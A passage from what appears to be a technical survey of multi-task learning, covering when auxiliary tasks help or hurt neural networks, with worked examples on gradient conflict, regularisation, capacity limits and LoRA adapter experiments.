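| Names | 9 | 22,100 | 90.60 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Traits | 11 | 20,000 | 70.42 | +1.24 | 13 | 9 |
| Supersenses | 83 | 20,000 | 62.36 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Only the gain on traits was statistically significant. Even that gain is the best of many results from one random seed, so a new run would probably show a smaller one. For frames, the best system was more than 8 points worse than the baseline. Martinez-Alonso and Plank link the difference to the labels, because auxiliary tasks helped when the main task had few labels and no long tail of rare ones. Comparing traits with supersenses supports this, since the text is identical and only the number of labels differs.

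The best system for traits used word frequency as its only auxiliary task. This task adds no new text or human annotation, so the gain cannot come from extra data. Relatedness, as Martinez-Alonso and Plank measured it, does not predict the task's effect well. They calculated how much of the variation in word frequency each main task's labels explain. The figure was 0.44 for traits, which improved, 0.47 for supersenses, which got worse, and 0.09 for opinions, which improved slightly.

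If auxiliary tasks helped mainly by reducing the capacity available for overfitting the main task, they should have helped more widely in Martinez-Alonso and Plank's experiments. The tagger could overfit, since its results were worse after 50 passes through the data than after 30, yet only 15 of the 110 systems beat their baselines. The benefit should also have been largest with the least main-task data, but cutting the training sets to a quarter, a half and three quarters of their size produced no new gains. With little main-task data, the auxiliary task dominated training.

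Crowding could still explain the loss on frame prediction if the task's 707 labels already used all of the network's capacity. In that case, a wider network should recover the loss. Martinez-Alonso and Plank multiplied the size of the hidden layers by the number of auxiliary tasks, but none of the resulting systems beat the best original one on any main task, including frames. A shortage of hidden units therefore does not seem to explain the loss.

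On traits, widening reduced the number of systems above the baseline from 13 to 9. Martinez-Alonso and Plank take this to confirm an idea they trace to Caruana, that tasks stop sharing in a wide layer because each can use its own units. The result fits forced sharing but is weak evidence for it. Crowding also predicts that a gain will shrink when units are plentiful. Multiplying the width by the number of auxiliary tasks leaves it unchanged when there is only one, so if they applied this rule literally, only the systems with two auxiliary tasks grew. They do not state whether they also widened the baseline. If they did not, the wider systems may have done worse because the training settings suited 100 units better than 200. They also did not examine which units each task used, so it is a guess that the tasks used separate ones.

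Another experiment in the paper comes close to the test with a smaller single-task network. Martinez-Alonso and Plank removed the part of the baseline that reads words letter by letter. This raised F1 by 2.91 on opinions, about three times the best multi-task gain, but lowered it by 3.62 on traits. Removing that part takes away information as well as capacity, but the results suggest that simplifying a single-task model can sometimes help more than adding an auxiliary task. They also suggest that reduced capacity does not explain the improvement on traits, the only task with a significant multi-task gain.

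### When linear tasks cannot help each other

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, give forced sharing a precise form for linear models. Suppose there are k regression tasks. Task i has a table of inputs Xᵢ with d columns and a list of labels yᵢ. The shared layer is a d × r matrix B, where r is its width, and the head of task i is a list Aᵢ of r numbers. The head and the shared layer together amount to a list of d weights, BAᵢ, and the joint loss is

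L = Σ ‖XᵢBAᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Wu and colleagues give a short proof that if r is at least k, this loss has an optimum at which no task affects any other.

1. On its own, task i has its lowest loss at some list of weights θᵢ, the ordinary least-squares solution.
2. The joint loss is a sum, so it can never be lower than the sum of these k separate minimums.
3. If r ≥ k, B has room for all the solutions. Make θᵢ its i-th column, and let Aᵢ be 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Then BAᵢ = θᵢ.
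4. Every task is now at its separate minimum, so the joint loss is as low as it can be, and joint training has produced exactly the single-task solutions.

For example, let two tasks score comments from two inputs, the number of insults and the number of threats. Each task has two training comments, one with a single insult and one with a single threat, so its two labels are also its least-squares weights. Suppose that the true weights are (1, 1) for both tasks, but that annotation errors have produced the labels (1.4, 0.6) for one task and (0.6, 1.4) for the other. With r = 2, the network fits these labels exactly, errors included. With r = 1, the shared layer holds only one direction, and each head can only rescale it. The direction that fits both sets of labels best is (1, 1), and the best scale for both heads is 1, so both tasks end up with the true weights. (The errors cancel exactly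 in this example. Real ones would cancel only in part.)

Now suppose that one task depends only on insults and the other only on threats, with true weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no annotation errors. A layer with r = 2 learns both perfectly. With r = 1, the smallest possible total squared error is 1. The network can reach it by learning one task perfectly and failing at the other, or by giving both tasks the weights (0.5, 0.5). Wu and colleagues show that for k tasks of this kind, the smallest possible error is k − r.

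| True weights of the two tasks | Width r | Training error, total | Squared distance from true weights, total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same, with noisy labels | 2 | 0 | 0.64 |
| The same, with noisy labels | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Different, with exact labels | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Different, with exact labels | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The narrow layer helps when the tasks are related and hurts when they are not, as forced sharing predicts. Crowding cannot explain the gain here, because a single linear task needs a width of only 1. The single-task network cannot shrink below that, so the improvement must come from the other task's labels.

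The argument also applies to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. If the shared part is large enough to hold all the single-task networks side by side, each head can use its own network. In *When Multi-Task Learning Works*, a less technical account of the research, Wu, Zhang and Ré turn this into a rule of thumb that the shared part should have less capacity than the single-task models have in total. If it is too large, it can memorise each task separately, and if it is too small, the tasks interfere with each other.

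Wu and colleagues tested the rule with a recurrent network on six text-classification datasets, most of them about sentiment. The best widths for the single-task networks ranged from 5 to 500 and added up to 1,205. The best width for the shared network was 100, with an average accuracy of 85.1% against 82.6% for the single-task networks. The test was limited because the widest shared network they tried had 500 units, so the search could not have found a best width above 1,205. The effect also varied widely between tasks. Accuracy on film-review sentiment rose from 82.3% to 90.8%, while accuracy on classifying questions by type, which has little to do with sentiment, fell from 85.7% to 78.7%. The film-review dataset is an extension of another of the six, and the datasets were split at random. Unless they removed duplicates, some of its test sentences may have appeared in the other dataset's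 training set and inflated the gain.

The proposition can be reconciled with Caruana's finding that multi-task networks larger than all the single-task networks combined still did better. Wu and colleagues prove only that an optimum without transfer exists when the layer is wide. If a task has fewer examples than inputs, many sets of weights fit its data equally well, and joint training may find a different set than single-task training does. Caruana also stopped training early, before the networks reached any optimum. The loss in the proposition omits the penalty on large weights that many training procedures include.

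### Transfer in infinitely wide networks

Heiss, Teichmann and Wutte (2021), in *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning*, proved that such a penalty can preserve transfer at any width. They studied ReLU networks that minimise the training loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of all squared parameters, and let the number of hidden units grow without limit.

One hidden unit is enough to show why tasks still share. Let v be its input weights, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights that connect it to two task heads. Doubling v and halving w₁ and w₂ leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because a ReLU unit's output scales with its input. Training can therefore choose the cheapest scaling, for which the penalty is

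2‖v‖ √(w₁² + w₂²)

If ‖v‖, w₁ and w₂ are all 1, a unit that serves both tasks adds 2√2, or about 2.83, to the penalty. Two separate units doing the same work add 2 each, or 4 in total. Sharing therefore lowers the penalty even though the network never runs out of units, but only if both tasks need the same feature. Heiss and colleagues give a more extreme case with three tasks. If two of them already use a feature at strength 100 each, letting the third use it at strength 1 raises √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃²) by only about 0.0035. If no task uses the feature yet, the increase is 1.

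A penalty has a similar effect in the example with insults and threats. We keep r = 2, where joint training had no effect without a penalty, and add to the loss 0.4 times the sum of the squared entries of B and the heads. The labels (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) equal a common part, (1, 1), plus or minus a difference of 0.4 × (1, −1). The penalty shrinks the common part by a fifth and the difference by a half, so the optimal weights are (1.0, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.0). Their total squared distance from the true weights is 0.32. Training each task alone with the same penalty shrinks both parts by about 26% and leaves a total squared distance of 0.62, so joint training now helps.

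Heiss and colleagues constructed two tasks with inputs x₁ and x₂ to prove that transfer occurs in the infinitely wide network. The first task has six examples, whose labels all equal x₂. The second has four, in which x₂ is always twice x₁ and the label equals x₁, so the label could depend on x₁, on x₂ or on both. With a very weak penalty, a network trained on the second task alone learns (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. Trained on both tasks, it learns x₂/2 for the second, because it already uses x₂ for the first. For a new input with x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 0, the prediction changes from 0.8 to 0.

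Whether this is an improvement depends on the true function. If the label is x₂/2, joint training has found the right function, but if it is x₁, the correct answer is 4 and joint training has made the prediction worse. Heiss and colleagues define a model as able to benefit from multi-task training if data for other tasks can change what it learns for a given task. Their theorem therefore shows that transfer persists, whether it improves predictions or makes them worse.

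Infinite width does remove transfer in some other settings. In well-known mathematical descriptions of very wide networks, training barely changes the hidden features, and the network behaves like a method that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. The penalty and the loss are then each a sum of separate terms, one per task, so the tasks have no effect on one another. The same happens when the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights. Transfer therefore depends on whether the tasks can influence the features, which an infinitely wide network may or may not allow.

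These results make width a poor measure of effective capacity. In the penalised network, adding hidden units beyond a certain number adds parameters but does not change the set of best solutions. For a network with one hidden layer, that number is at most the number of tasks times the total number of training examples, plus one, or 21 units in the example with x₁ and x₂. The penalty limits what the network can fit, and bounds on Rademacher complexity can likewise depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Heiss and colleagues assume that training finds the exact minimum of the penalised loss, which ordinary gradient descent may not do. Even so, their result means that only widening the shared layers, as in Martinez-Alonso and Plank's test, may change effective capacity much less than the number of added units suggests.

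## Extra tasks as regularisation during training

A penalty on large weights, like the one Heiss and colleagues studied, changes which function training finds among those that fit the data, without limiting which functions the network can represent. An extra task can do the same without using up capacity or making tasks compete for scarce units.

Suppose a program scores comments as a₁ × insults + a₂ × threats, and its only training comment contains one insult and one threat and has the label 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it, such as (1, 1), (2, 0) or (−3, 5). A very weak penalty on squared weights selects (1, 1). Now suppose we replace that penalty with a second task, which has enough data to determine its weights as (1.8, 0.2). If the training objective also penalises any difference between the two tasks' weights, the first task ends up with (1.8, 0.2) too. The other solutions are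 still possible, but training no longer finds them. This is an improvement only if the right weights for the two tasks are similar.

### What combining many linear tasks amounts to

Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou (2026), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning*, calculated what such a pull does when there are many tasks. Each of their T tasks has a label that depends on a weighted sum of p inputs, and the true weights of task t are

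ξₜ = v₀ + σvₜ

Here v₀ is common to all the tasks and vₜ belongs to task t alone. Both have length 1 and random directions. The similarity of the tasks is ρ = 1/(1 + σ²), which is 1 for identical tasks and close to 0 when the task-specific part dominates. The model sees only k of the p inputs, so the missing ones act as noise in the labels. Training minimises the sum over all tasks of

average loss on task t + (γ₁/2)‖wₜ‖² + (γ₂/2)‖wₜ − w̄‖²

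where wₜ holds the learned weights for task t and w̄ is their mean over all the tasks. The γ₁ term is an ordinary penalty on squared weights, known as a ridge penalty. The γ₂ term pulls every task towards the mean, which makes this a linear version of soft parameter sharing. With γ₂ = 0, each task trains alone.

The analysis has three steps.

1. The numbers of examples, inputs and visible inputs grow together in fixed proportions. Chance variation averages out, and each task's test error converges to a value that depends on a problem with only three unknowns.
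2. The number of tasks then grows too. In the limit, T drops out of the problem, so each task has a problem of its own.
3. Alrashdi and colleagues look for a single-task objective with the same test error as joint training.

The objective they find is

average loss on task t + ((γ₁ + γ₂)/2)‖wₜ‖² − (γ₂R/2)(ξ̄ₜ·wₜ)²

where ξ̄ₜ is the visible part of the true weights, scaled to length 1, and R is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the similarity ρ. Compared with training alone, there is an extra ridge penalty of strength γ₂ and a discount for weights that point in the true direction.

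If the tasks have nothing in common, their weights point in all directions and the mean is close to zero, so pulling weights towards the mean pulls them towards zero. Then R = 0 and only the ridge penalty remains. If the tasks are identical, their errors cancel in the mean, so it points in the true direction and R = 1. With γ₁ = 0.1 and γ₂ = 1, the penalty factor is then 0.1 for the part of wₜ along the true direction and 1.1 for the rest, which is all error. An ordinary ridge penalty of 1.1 would shrink both parts equally.

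Nobody could train with the single-task objective directly, because it contains the true weights, which are unknown. The other tasks provide an estimate of them. An engineer can add the ridge part without any other tasks by raising γ₁. In a simulation with four tasks, Alrashdi and colleagues found that separate training did better than joint training when task similarity was low, presumably because the added ridge penalty was stronger than the task needed.

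They also examined double descent. Classically, test error falls as a model gets more parameters, then rises as the model starts to overfit. In double descent, the error rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak comes at the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. At that point very few solutions fit the data, and they fit its noise too. With more parameters, many solutions fit, and training can find one with smaller weights.

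For linear regression on one task, the error peaks when the model has as many weights as examples. Joint training on T tasks moves the peak to a larger number of weights, and a stronger pull moves it further, up to T times as many. This is because a very strong pull forces all the tasks to use the same weights, which must then fit T times as many examples. With three tasks of 100 examples each, the peak can move from 100 weights to almost 300. That helps a model with 100 weights, but it could hurt one with 300, which would be well past the peak if it trained alone. In the classification model, a weak pull reduced the peak, and a stronger one brought it back at a larger size. With a very large number of tasks, the plotted error fell steadily, with no peak. Alrashdi and colleagues derived the error curves mathematically, but they only observed the delay of the peak in the plots and did not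 prove it.

These results all assume independent, normally distributed inputs and the same visible inputs for every task. The single-task objective also requires equal training sets and very many tasks, although the theoretical error is close to its limit at about 80 tasks. Simulations with up to 20 tasks matched the theory well. The larger restriction is that the model has no hidden layer, so it cannot learn features shared across tasks. The engineer also adds the pull between tasks as a term in the objective, whereas a network with shared layers has no such term.

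### Fitting several tasks with the smallest weights

Sharing layers between tasks can itself favour some solutions over others. In *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions*, Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak (2024) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output per task, where every training input has a label for every task. They looked for the network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all those that fit every label exactly.

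With a single numerical input, each output is a chain of straight line segments, and each hidden unit makes the outputs bend at one point. A bend changes the slope of each task's output, and its contribution to the penalty is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. With only one task, the contribution is proportional to the size of the slope change.

For example, a task might have inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with labels 0, 0, 1 and 3. Joining the points with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, so there are two bends of size 1 and the penalty is 2. A curve that stays flat until 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 also goes through every point. It has one bend of size 2, so its penalty is the same. At 1.5, the first curve predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0. Infinitely many curves between them have the same penalty, and which one training produces depends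 on the random starting weights.

We can now add a second task with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the same inputs. If both outputs bend at the data points, they can share two units, each of which adds √(1² + 1²) to the penalty, for a total of 2.83. If the first output bends at 1.5 instead, it needs its own unit, which adds 2, and the second output still needs two bends of size 1, so the total is 4. The penalty now favours straight lines between the points for the first task, even though the second task has no label at 1.5.

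Nakhleh and colleagues prove that this connect-the-dots solution always has the lowest possible cost. It is also the only solution unless, at two neighbouring points, the slope changes of all the tasks are in exactly the same proportions and directions. This has probability zero when there are two or more tasks and the labels vary continuously. Duplicating the main task does not help, because the slope changes in the example would then be (1, 1) at both points and all the original solutions would remain.

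Kernel regression, the method Caruana tried on the pneumonia data, also gives the connect-the-dots solution if the similarity of two inputs is defined as 1 plus the distance from the leftmost training input to the closer of the two.

With several inputs there is no such exact result, but many tasks together produce something close to kernel regression. Let v be the weight from a hidden unit to one task, and c the combined size of its weights to all the others. The unit's cost is then

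√(v² + c²) ≈ c + v²/(2c)

when v is much smaller than c. Reusing a unit is therefore cheap, as in Heiss and colleagues' example with three tasks, and the form of the penalty changes too. A single task has a penalty of |v| per unit, which favours solutions with few active units. A penalty on v² favours spreading the work over many units, particularly those that other tasks use heavily. Fitting a weighted sum of given features with a penalty on squared weights is a form of kernel regression, in which two inputs count as similar if they activate the same units. Nakhleh and colleagues prove that the approximation gets better as the number of tasks grows, provided that their order is random. Unlike in the infinitely wide networks without transfer, the features here still depend on all the tasks' labels.

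### Do the extra labels need to mean anything?

The tasks don't have to be related for this result to hold, and Nakhleh and colleagues showed this with random labels. They trained three networks with different starting weights on the same five points and got three different curves. When they added a second task, with five labels drawn from a normal distribution, all three networks learned the connect-the-dots solution for the first task.

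The other demonstration had two inputs and eight data points, four at the corners of a square, labelled 0, and four at the corners of a smaller square inside it, labelled 1. Training single-task networks again produced visibly different surfaces, all with the lowest possible penalty. When the researchers added 100 tasks with coin-flip labels, the surfaces for the original task became nearly identical and often much smoother.

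So an unrelated task can have a regularising effect. It can change what a network learns for the main task and make the result less dependent on chance. It is less clear whether this is a benefit, because Nakhleh and colleagues did not measure error on new data in these demonstrations, and a smoother fit is more accurate only if the true function is smooth. Random labels also provide the same preference whatever the main task is, so an engineer could get a similar effect from kernel regression, without any extra tasks. Only related tasks can add information about the main task, which is necessary for the gains that Caruana's mechanisms describe.

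Random labels have helped less in experiments on real data. Caruana found that shuffling the auxiliary labels removed the benefit. *ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019) reported a larger test on a network that detects malicious software. The auxiliary tasks were to predict how many antivirus products flagged a file, which of nine products did so, and which of 11 descriptive tags applied. With 9 million training files, these tasks raised the detection rate from 86.4% to 92.2% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

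The researchers then replaced the informative tasks with a random label for each file, an exact copy of the main label, or a copy that the network had to predict as a number. None of these significantly improved on the baseline, and the numerical copy seemed to make the network worse. The null result for the exact copy is what the ReLU theory would predict. The null result for random labels does not contradict the theory, because the network never learned them and output 0.5 for every file on that task. The theorem applies to networks that fit every label exactly, which is easy with five points but evidently did not happen with 9 million files. Random labels may therefore regularise a network only when the dataset is small enough for it to memorise them.

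Rudd and colleagues did find one sign of regularisation from the informative tasks. With these tasks, the standard deviation of the detection rate across five runs fell from 3.1 to 0.4 percentage points. A second task similarly removed the differences between runs in the ReLU networks, but better features could also have made the detection rate more consistent.

One penalty can produce both regularisation and shared features, so the two explanations don't really compete. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, analysed joint training on two tasks with the smallest possible weights. This weight penalty keeps the number of new features small and favours reusing those that the auxiliary task relies on. In simulations where each task depended on 40 of 1,000 inputs and the tasks shared 20 or 30 of these, joint training generalised better than single-task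 training.

Joint training helped less when the tasks needed similar but not identical features, because the network used separate units for each task's version of a feature. In these cases, joint training beat single-task training only when there were few examples. Training on the auxiliary task first and then fine-tuning on the main task worked better, because fine-tuning could adjust the existing features.

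### How an auxiliary task can steady training

The accounts so far concern which solution has the lowest penalty. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, describe a benefit that exists even when the best solution is the same with and without the auxiliary task. They use a teacher-student set-up, in which one network, the teacher, produces the labels and another, the student, learns to reproduce them. The student has as many hidden units as the teacher, so it can match it perfectly. Both have a main head with weights v and an auxiliary head with weights u, and the training loss is

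L = L_main + βL_aux

The same teacher produces both sets of labels, so its weights are optimal for both tasks for any value of β. Every training step uses a new example, so the student cannot overfit a fixed sample.

The student still never matches the teacher exactly, because the labels contain random noise and the learning rate stays constant. Each noisy label pushes the weights slightly off course, and later examples pull them back. The error levels off where the two effects balance. In a linear network without an auxiliary task, this happens at

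ε₀ = μσ²‖v‖²/2

where μ is the learning rate and σ² is now the variance of the label noise. An auxiliary task adds to both effects, but unequally. Its pull towards the optimum is proportional to β, while the variance of the noise it adds is proportional to β². A small β therefore brings more pull than noise.

Suppose that the two tasks are identical apart from independent noise in their labels. Training on both is then equivalent to training on one task with a learning rate of μ(1 + β) and a noise variance of σ²(1 + β²)/(1 + β)². The error is proportional to the product of the two, so relative to ε₀ it is (1 + β²)/(1 + β). Setting the derivative to zero gives β² + 2β − 1 = 0, and the best weight is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. For linear tasks that are not identical, the relative error is

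1 − ρ²β(1 − β)/(1 + β)

where ρ is now the correlation between the weights of the two heads. A lower correlation makes the gain smaller but does not change the best β.

| β | Learning rate (identical tasks) | Noise variance (identical tasks) | Error, ρ = 1 | Error, ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

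All values are relative to training without the auxiliary task. Equal weights bring no gain, because the doubled learning rate cancels the halved noise. The best β also depends on how noisy the auxiliary labels are. If the standard deviation of their noise is twice that of the main task's, the best β falls to 0.12, and any weight above 0.25 is worse than leaving the auxiliary task out. If it is half that of the main task's, the best β is 1.24, which gives the auxiliary task more weight than the main one.

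For networks with nonlinear units, there is usually no such formula. Milanesio and colleagues instead express the balance as an equation between matrices:

HC + CH = μΣ

C describes how far the weights typically stray from the optimum, H how strongly the loss pulls them back, and Σ the noise in the gradient. With a single weight, C is μΣ/(2H). The researchers solve the equation numerically for many values of β and choose the one with the lowest main-task error. In the networks they sampled, the best β was never above 0.41 with S-shaped units, but sometimes was with ReLU units.

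The nonlinear case also shows that correlation between labels is a poor measure of how related two tasks are, as Caruana found with A + B and A − B. Suppose the main task is the sum of two hidden units and the auxiliary task is their difference, so that ρ = 0. In a linear network, the auxiliary task makes no difference at any β. With ReLU units, the balance equation gives a main-task error 13% lower at β = 0.41. When only one unit is active, both labels are noisy readings of it, so the network can average out the noise. This is close to what Caruana called data amplification, and it depends on the tasks sharing features, which the shared teacher guarantees. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect random auxiliary labels to help.

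Milanesio and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that an auxiliary task can help the student get near the optimum at all. Of the 900 combinations of teacher and starting weights they followed, 825 reached the predicted error with the auxiliary task at β = 0.41, compared with 457 without it.

The practical value of the noise effect is uncertain. One equally noisy auxiliary task can reduce ε₀ by 17% in the linear model, whereas halving the learning rate halves ε₀ but makes training take longer. The formulas are accurate only when the learning rate is small, the inputs are normally distributed and the head weights are fixed at the teacher's values.

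### Telling these effects apart in larger models

If the auxiliary task acts only as a generic penalty, a single-task baseline with a well-tuned penalty should match the multi-task model, and random auxiliary labels should also help as long as the network can fit them. Neither should be true if the gain comes from shared features that depend on information in the auxiliary labels. The gain that Milanesio and colleagues describe would persist with unlimited data, unlike one that depends on the main task having little data, but it would shrink towards zero in absolute terms as the learning rate fell.

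Rudd and colleagues' experiment supports the informative-labels explanation for one large classifier. The theories are only a loose guide to language models, because they cover networks with at most one hidden layer, usually trained from random starting weights. A language model has many layers and starts fine-tuning from weights that already encode a great deal about text. Nakhleh and colleagues also assume that every input has a label for every task, which can be true of a safety dataset with several labels per text but not of a mixture of separate datasets.

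There is some evidence that the benefit of joint training depends on the architecture. Lippl and Lindsey tested their ideas on photographs, where the main task was to tell two categories apart and the auxiliary task was to classify the other 98. Joint training improved a convolutional network, a standard design for images. It did not help a vision transformer similarly, although training on the auxiliary task first and fine-tuning afterwards did help. The vision transformer's design is closer to that of a language model. Lippl and Lindsey acknowledge that a theory of shallow networks cannot explain differences between deep architectures. Claims about regularisation in large models therefore need testing on those models, including the claim that learning to generate text regularises a reward model (one that scores responses by human preference).

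## Why some tasks make each other worse

Negative transfer has several causes, which need different remedies. The tasks may together need more information than the shared layers can hold. Their gradients may conflict, so a training step that helps one task hurts another. Their inputs may differ so much that a feature one task depends on hardly varies in the other task's data. Finally, one task may have so many examples, or such a large loss, that training mostly optimises for that task.

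### Opposing gradients

Suppose a program gives each comment the score a × insults + b × threats, and two tasks share both weights. Task 1 is to rate rudeness. Its data are a comment with a single insult, labelled 4, and a comment with a single threat, labelled 1. Task 2 is to rate danger relative to the average comment, and its labels for the same two comments are −1 and 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

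L₁ = ½[(a − 4)² + (b − 1)²]

L₂ = ½[(a + 1)² + (b − 1)²]

If training starts at a = b = 0, the loss falls fastest in the direction (4, 1) for task 1 and (−1, 1) for task 2. Raising b helps both tasks, but raising a helps task 1 and hurts task 2. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Here it is (−4 + 1)/(√17 × √2), or −0.51. Researchers say two gradients conflict when this number is negative.

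The two directions add up to (3, 2). A step of a tenth of that lowers L₁ but raises L₂, because the gradients conflict and Task 1's is about three times as long as Task 2's. If L₁ gets a weight of ⅓, a step of a tenth of the new sum lowers both losses.

Gradient projection is another way to avoid the harm. When g₁ and g₂ conflict, PCGrad, a widely used method, replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

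and does the same for g₂ with the roles reversed. This removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. Task 1's direction becomes (2.5, 2.5), which is at right angles to (−1, 1), and task 2's becomes (−0.29, 1.18).

| Method | Direction of the step | L₁ after it | L₂ after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | – | 8.50 | 1.00 |
| Plain sum | (3, 2) | 7.17 | 1.17 |
| Weight of ⅓ on L₁ | (0.33, 1.33) | 8.24 | 0.91 |
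| Projection | (2.21, 3.68) | 7.34 | 0.94 |

None of these methods finds a value of a that suits both tasks. Training on the plain sum ends at (1.5, 1), where both losses are about 3.1. With the weight of ⅓, it ends at (0.25, 1), where L₁ is 7.0 and L₂ is 0.8. Projection can stop anywhere between (−1, 1) and (4, 1), because the gradients there point in exactly opposite directions and the method removes both. Both losses can reach zero only if each task has its own a, though b can stay shared.

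Two tasks can conflict at one training step even when the same weights fit both. Suppose task 1 has one comment, with one insult and one threat, labelled 2, and task 2 has one comment, with one insult and two threats, labelled 3. The weights (1, 1) fit both. At (4, −1), however, the first score is too high by 1 and the second is too low by 1, and the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is −0.95.

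Gradient conflict is an unreliable guide to performance. *EEG-HealthLLM* (2026), which adapted one language model to several health assessments from brain recordings, found that the degree of conflict did not simply correspond to test results. One task can also harm another when their gradients barely conflict. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model in which training on biomedical data made it worse at predicting computer code, although the two gradients were nearly at right angles. When gradients are at right angles, a training step on one task leaves the other's loss unchanged only if the step is very small, and training takes many steps.

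### Unequal data and loss

The size of a task's loss can depend on an arbitrary choice of units. For example, the squared error in predicting response times is a million times larger in milliseconds than in seconds. If the losses were simply added, using milliseconds would make this task dominate the others. A task with far more data than the others can also dominate, as the auxiliary tasks did in Martinez-Alonso and Plank's experiments with little main-task data.

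Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, trained a network on images of two overlapping handwritten digits. The network had to classify one digit and redraw the other, and the gradients of these tasks differ in size. When the two losses were simply added, classification was 1.0% worse than the single-task baseline and redrawing was 16.9% worse. With CAGrad, an algorithm that combines the gradients without neglecting any task, classification was 1.7% worse and redrawing 2.6% worse. Most of the harm to redrawing therefore came from imbalance, which better weighting can correct.

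When the network had to redraw both digits, the losses were on the same scale, but it still did about 20% worse than the baselines. None of the balancing algorithms improved much on simply adding the losses, so balancing evidently cannot remove every kind of interference.

### How much a shared representation can hold

In *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, Khan (2026) derives a limit on what one representation can predict, using three quantities from information theory, all measured in bits.

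- The entropy H(Y) of a label Y is the uncertainty about it. A yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit.
- The mutual information I(Z; Y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears when the representation Z is known.
- The total correlation TC is the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It measures redundancy, and it is zero when the labels are independent.

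Suppose the representation can hold at most C bits about the input X, so that I(Z; X) ≤ C. The capacity-redundancy inequality for T tasks is then

I(Z; Y₁) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC(Y₁, …, Y_T)

The proof starts from an exact identity, in which the left-hand side equals

I(Z; Y₁, …, Y_T) + TC(Y₁, …, Y_T) − Δ

Δ is the total correlation that remains among the labels once Z is known. The first term is at most C, because a representation computed from the input cannot contain more information about the labels than about the input. Δ is never negative, so leaving it out cannot lower the total.

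For example, suppose a representation holds 1 bit and each of two tasks has a 1-bit label. If both tasks are to detect whether a comment contains an insult, their labels are identical. The separate entropies add up to 2 bits and the joint entropy is 1 bit, so TC is 1 bit and the limit is 2 bits. A representation that stores the label reaches this limit because the same bit serves both tasks.

If the second task is instead to detect threats, and insults and threats occur independently, each in half of all comments, then TC is 0 and the limit falls to 1 bit. How close the representation gets to that limit depends on what it stores.

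| Labels | What the 1-bit representation stores | Bits about task 1 | Bits about task 2 | Total | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | Is there an insult? | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent | Is there an insult? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent | Are there both? | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1 |
| Independent | Is there exactly one of the two? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row shows the role of Δ. Knowing that a comment contains exactly one of the two doesn't help predict which one, so each head performs at chance. The representation does hold 1 bit of information about the pair of labels, but that bit is only useful for deducing one label once the other is known. Δ is therefore also 1 bit, and it cancels the information about the pair.

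The inequality implies that the average information per task is at most (C + TC)/T. With ten independent 1-bit tasks and a 5-bit representation, the limit is half a bit per task, and adding tasks lowers it unless capacity grows too. Because this is an upper bound, it makes harm unavoidable only when capacity is scarce. That is hard to tell for a neural network, because a single hidden unit with unlimited precision could in principle encode any number of bits. Khan therefore has to assume some noise in the representation to give it a finite capacity.

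### A rule for when to share

Khan also derives a rule for dividing tasks into clusters, each with its own representation and a part of the total capacity. Compared with one representation for all the tasks, the total information changes by

(Δ_shared − ΣΔₖ) − TC_between

where Δₖ is the dependence left over within cluster k and TC_between is the redundancy between labels in different clusters. Clustering is better if and only if it removes more leftover dependence than it gives up in redundancy. With the identical tasks above and a total of 1 bit, separating them costs 1 bit, because only one of them can then have the stored answer. With the independent tasks, separation gains 1 bit over the useless representation in the last row and nothing over the one that stores whether there is an insult.

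The rule holds exactly only if each representation fills its whole capacity with information about the labels. A single shared representation could hold every cluster's representation side by side within the same total capacity, so the best shared representation can never be worse than clustering. If clustering performs better, training has failed to find the best shared representation, and scarce capacity is not the whole explanation.

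### Tests with low-rank adapters

Khan tested these ideas with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product BA to it. The matrix A reduces the layer's input to r numbers, and B turns these into a correction to the output. The rank r limits what this pair of matrices, called the adapter, can learn.

Using a frozen BERT model and eight GLUE tasks, Khan compared one adapter shared by all the tasks, six adapters for clusters of tasks with similar gradients, and a separate adapter for each of the eight tasks. The total rank was the same in all three setups. Scores are averages over the tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs (six or seven at rank 64).

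| Total rank | One shared adapter | Clustered | Private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.712 ± 0.010 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.711 ± 0.010 | – | – |
| 8 | 0.712 ± 0.009 | 0.723 ± 0.003 | 0.720 ± 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.709 ± 0.009 | 0.721 ± 0.003 | 0.724 ± 0.005 |
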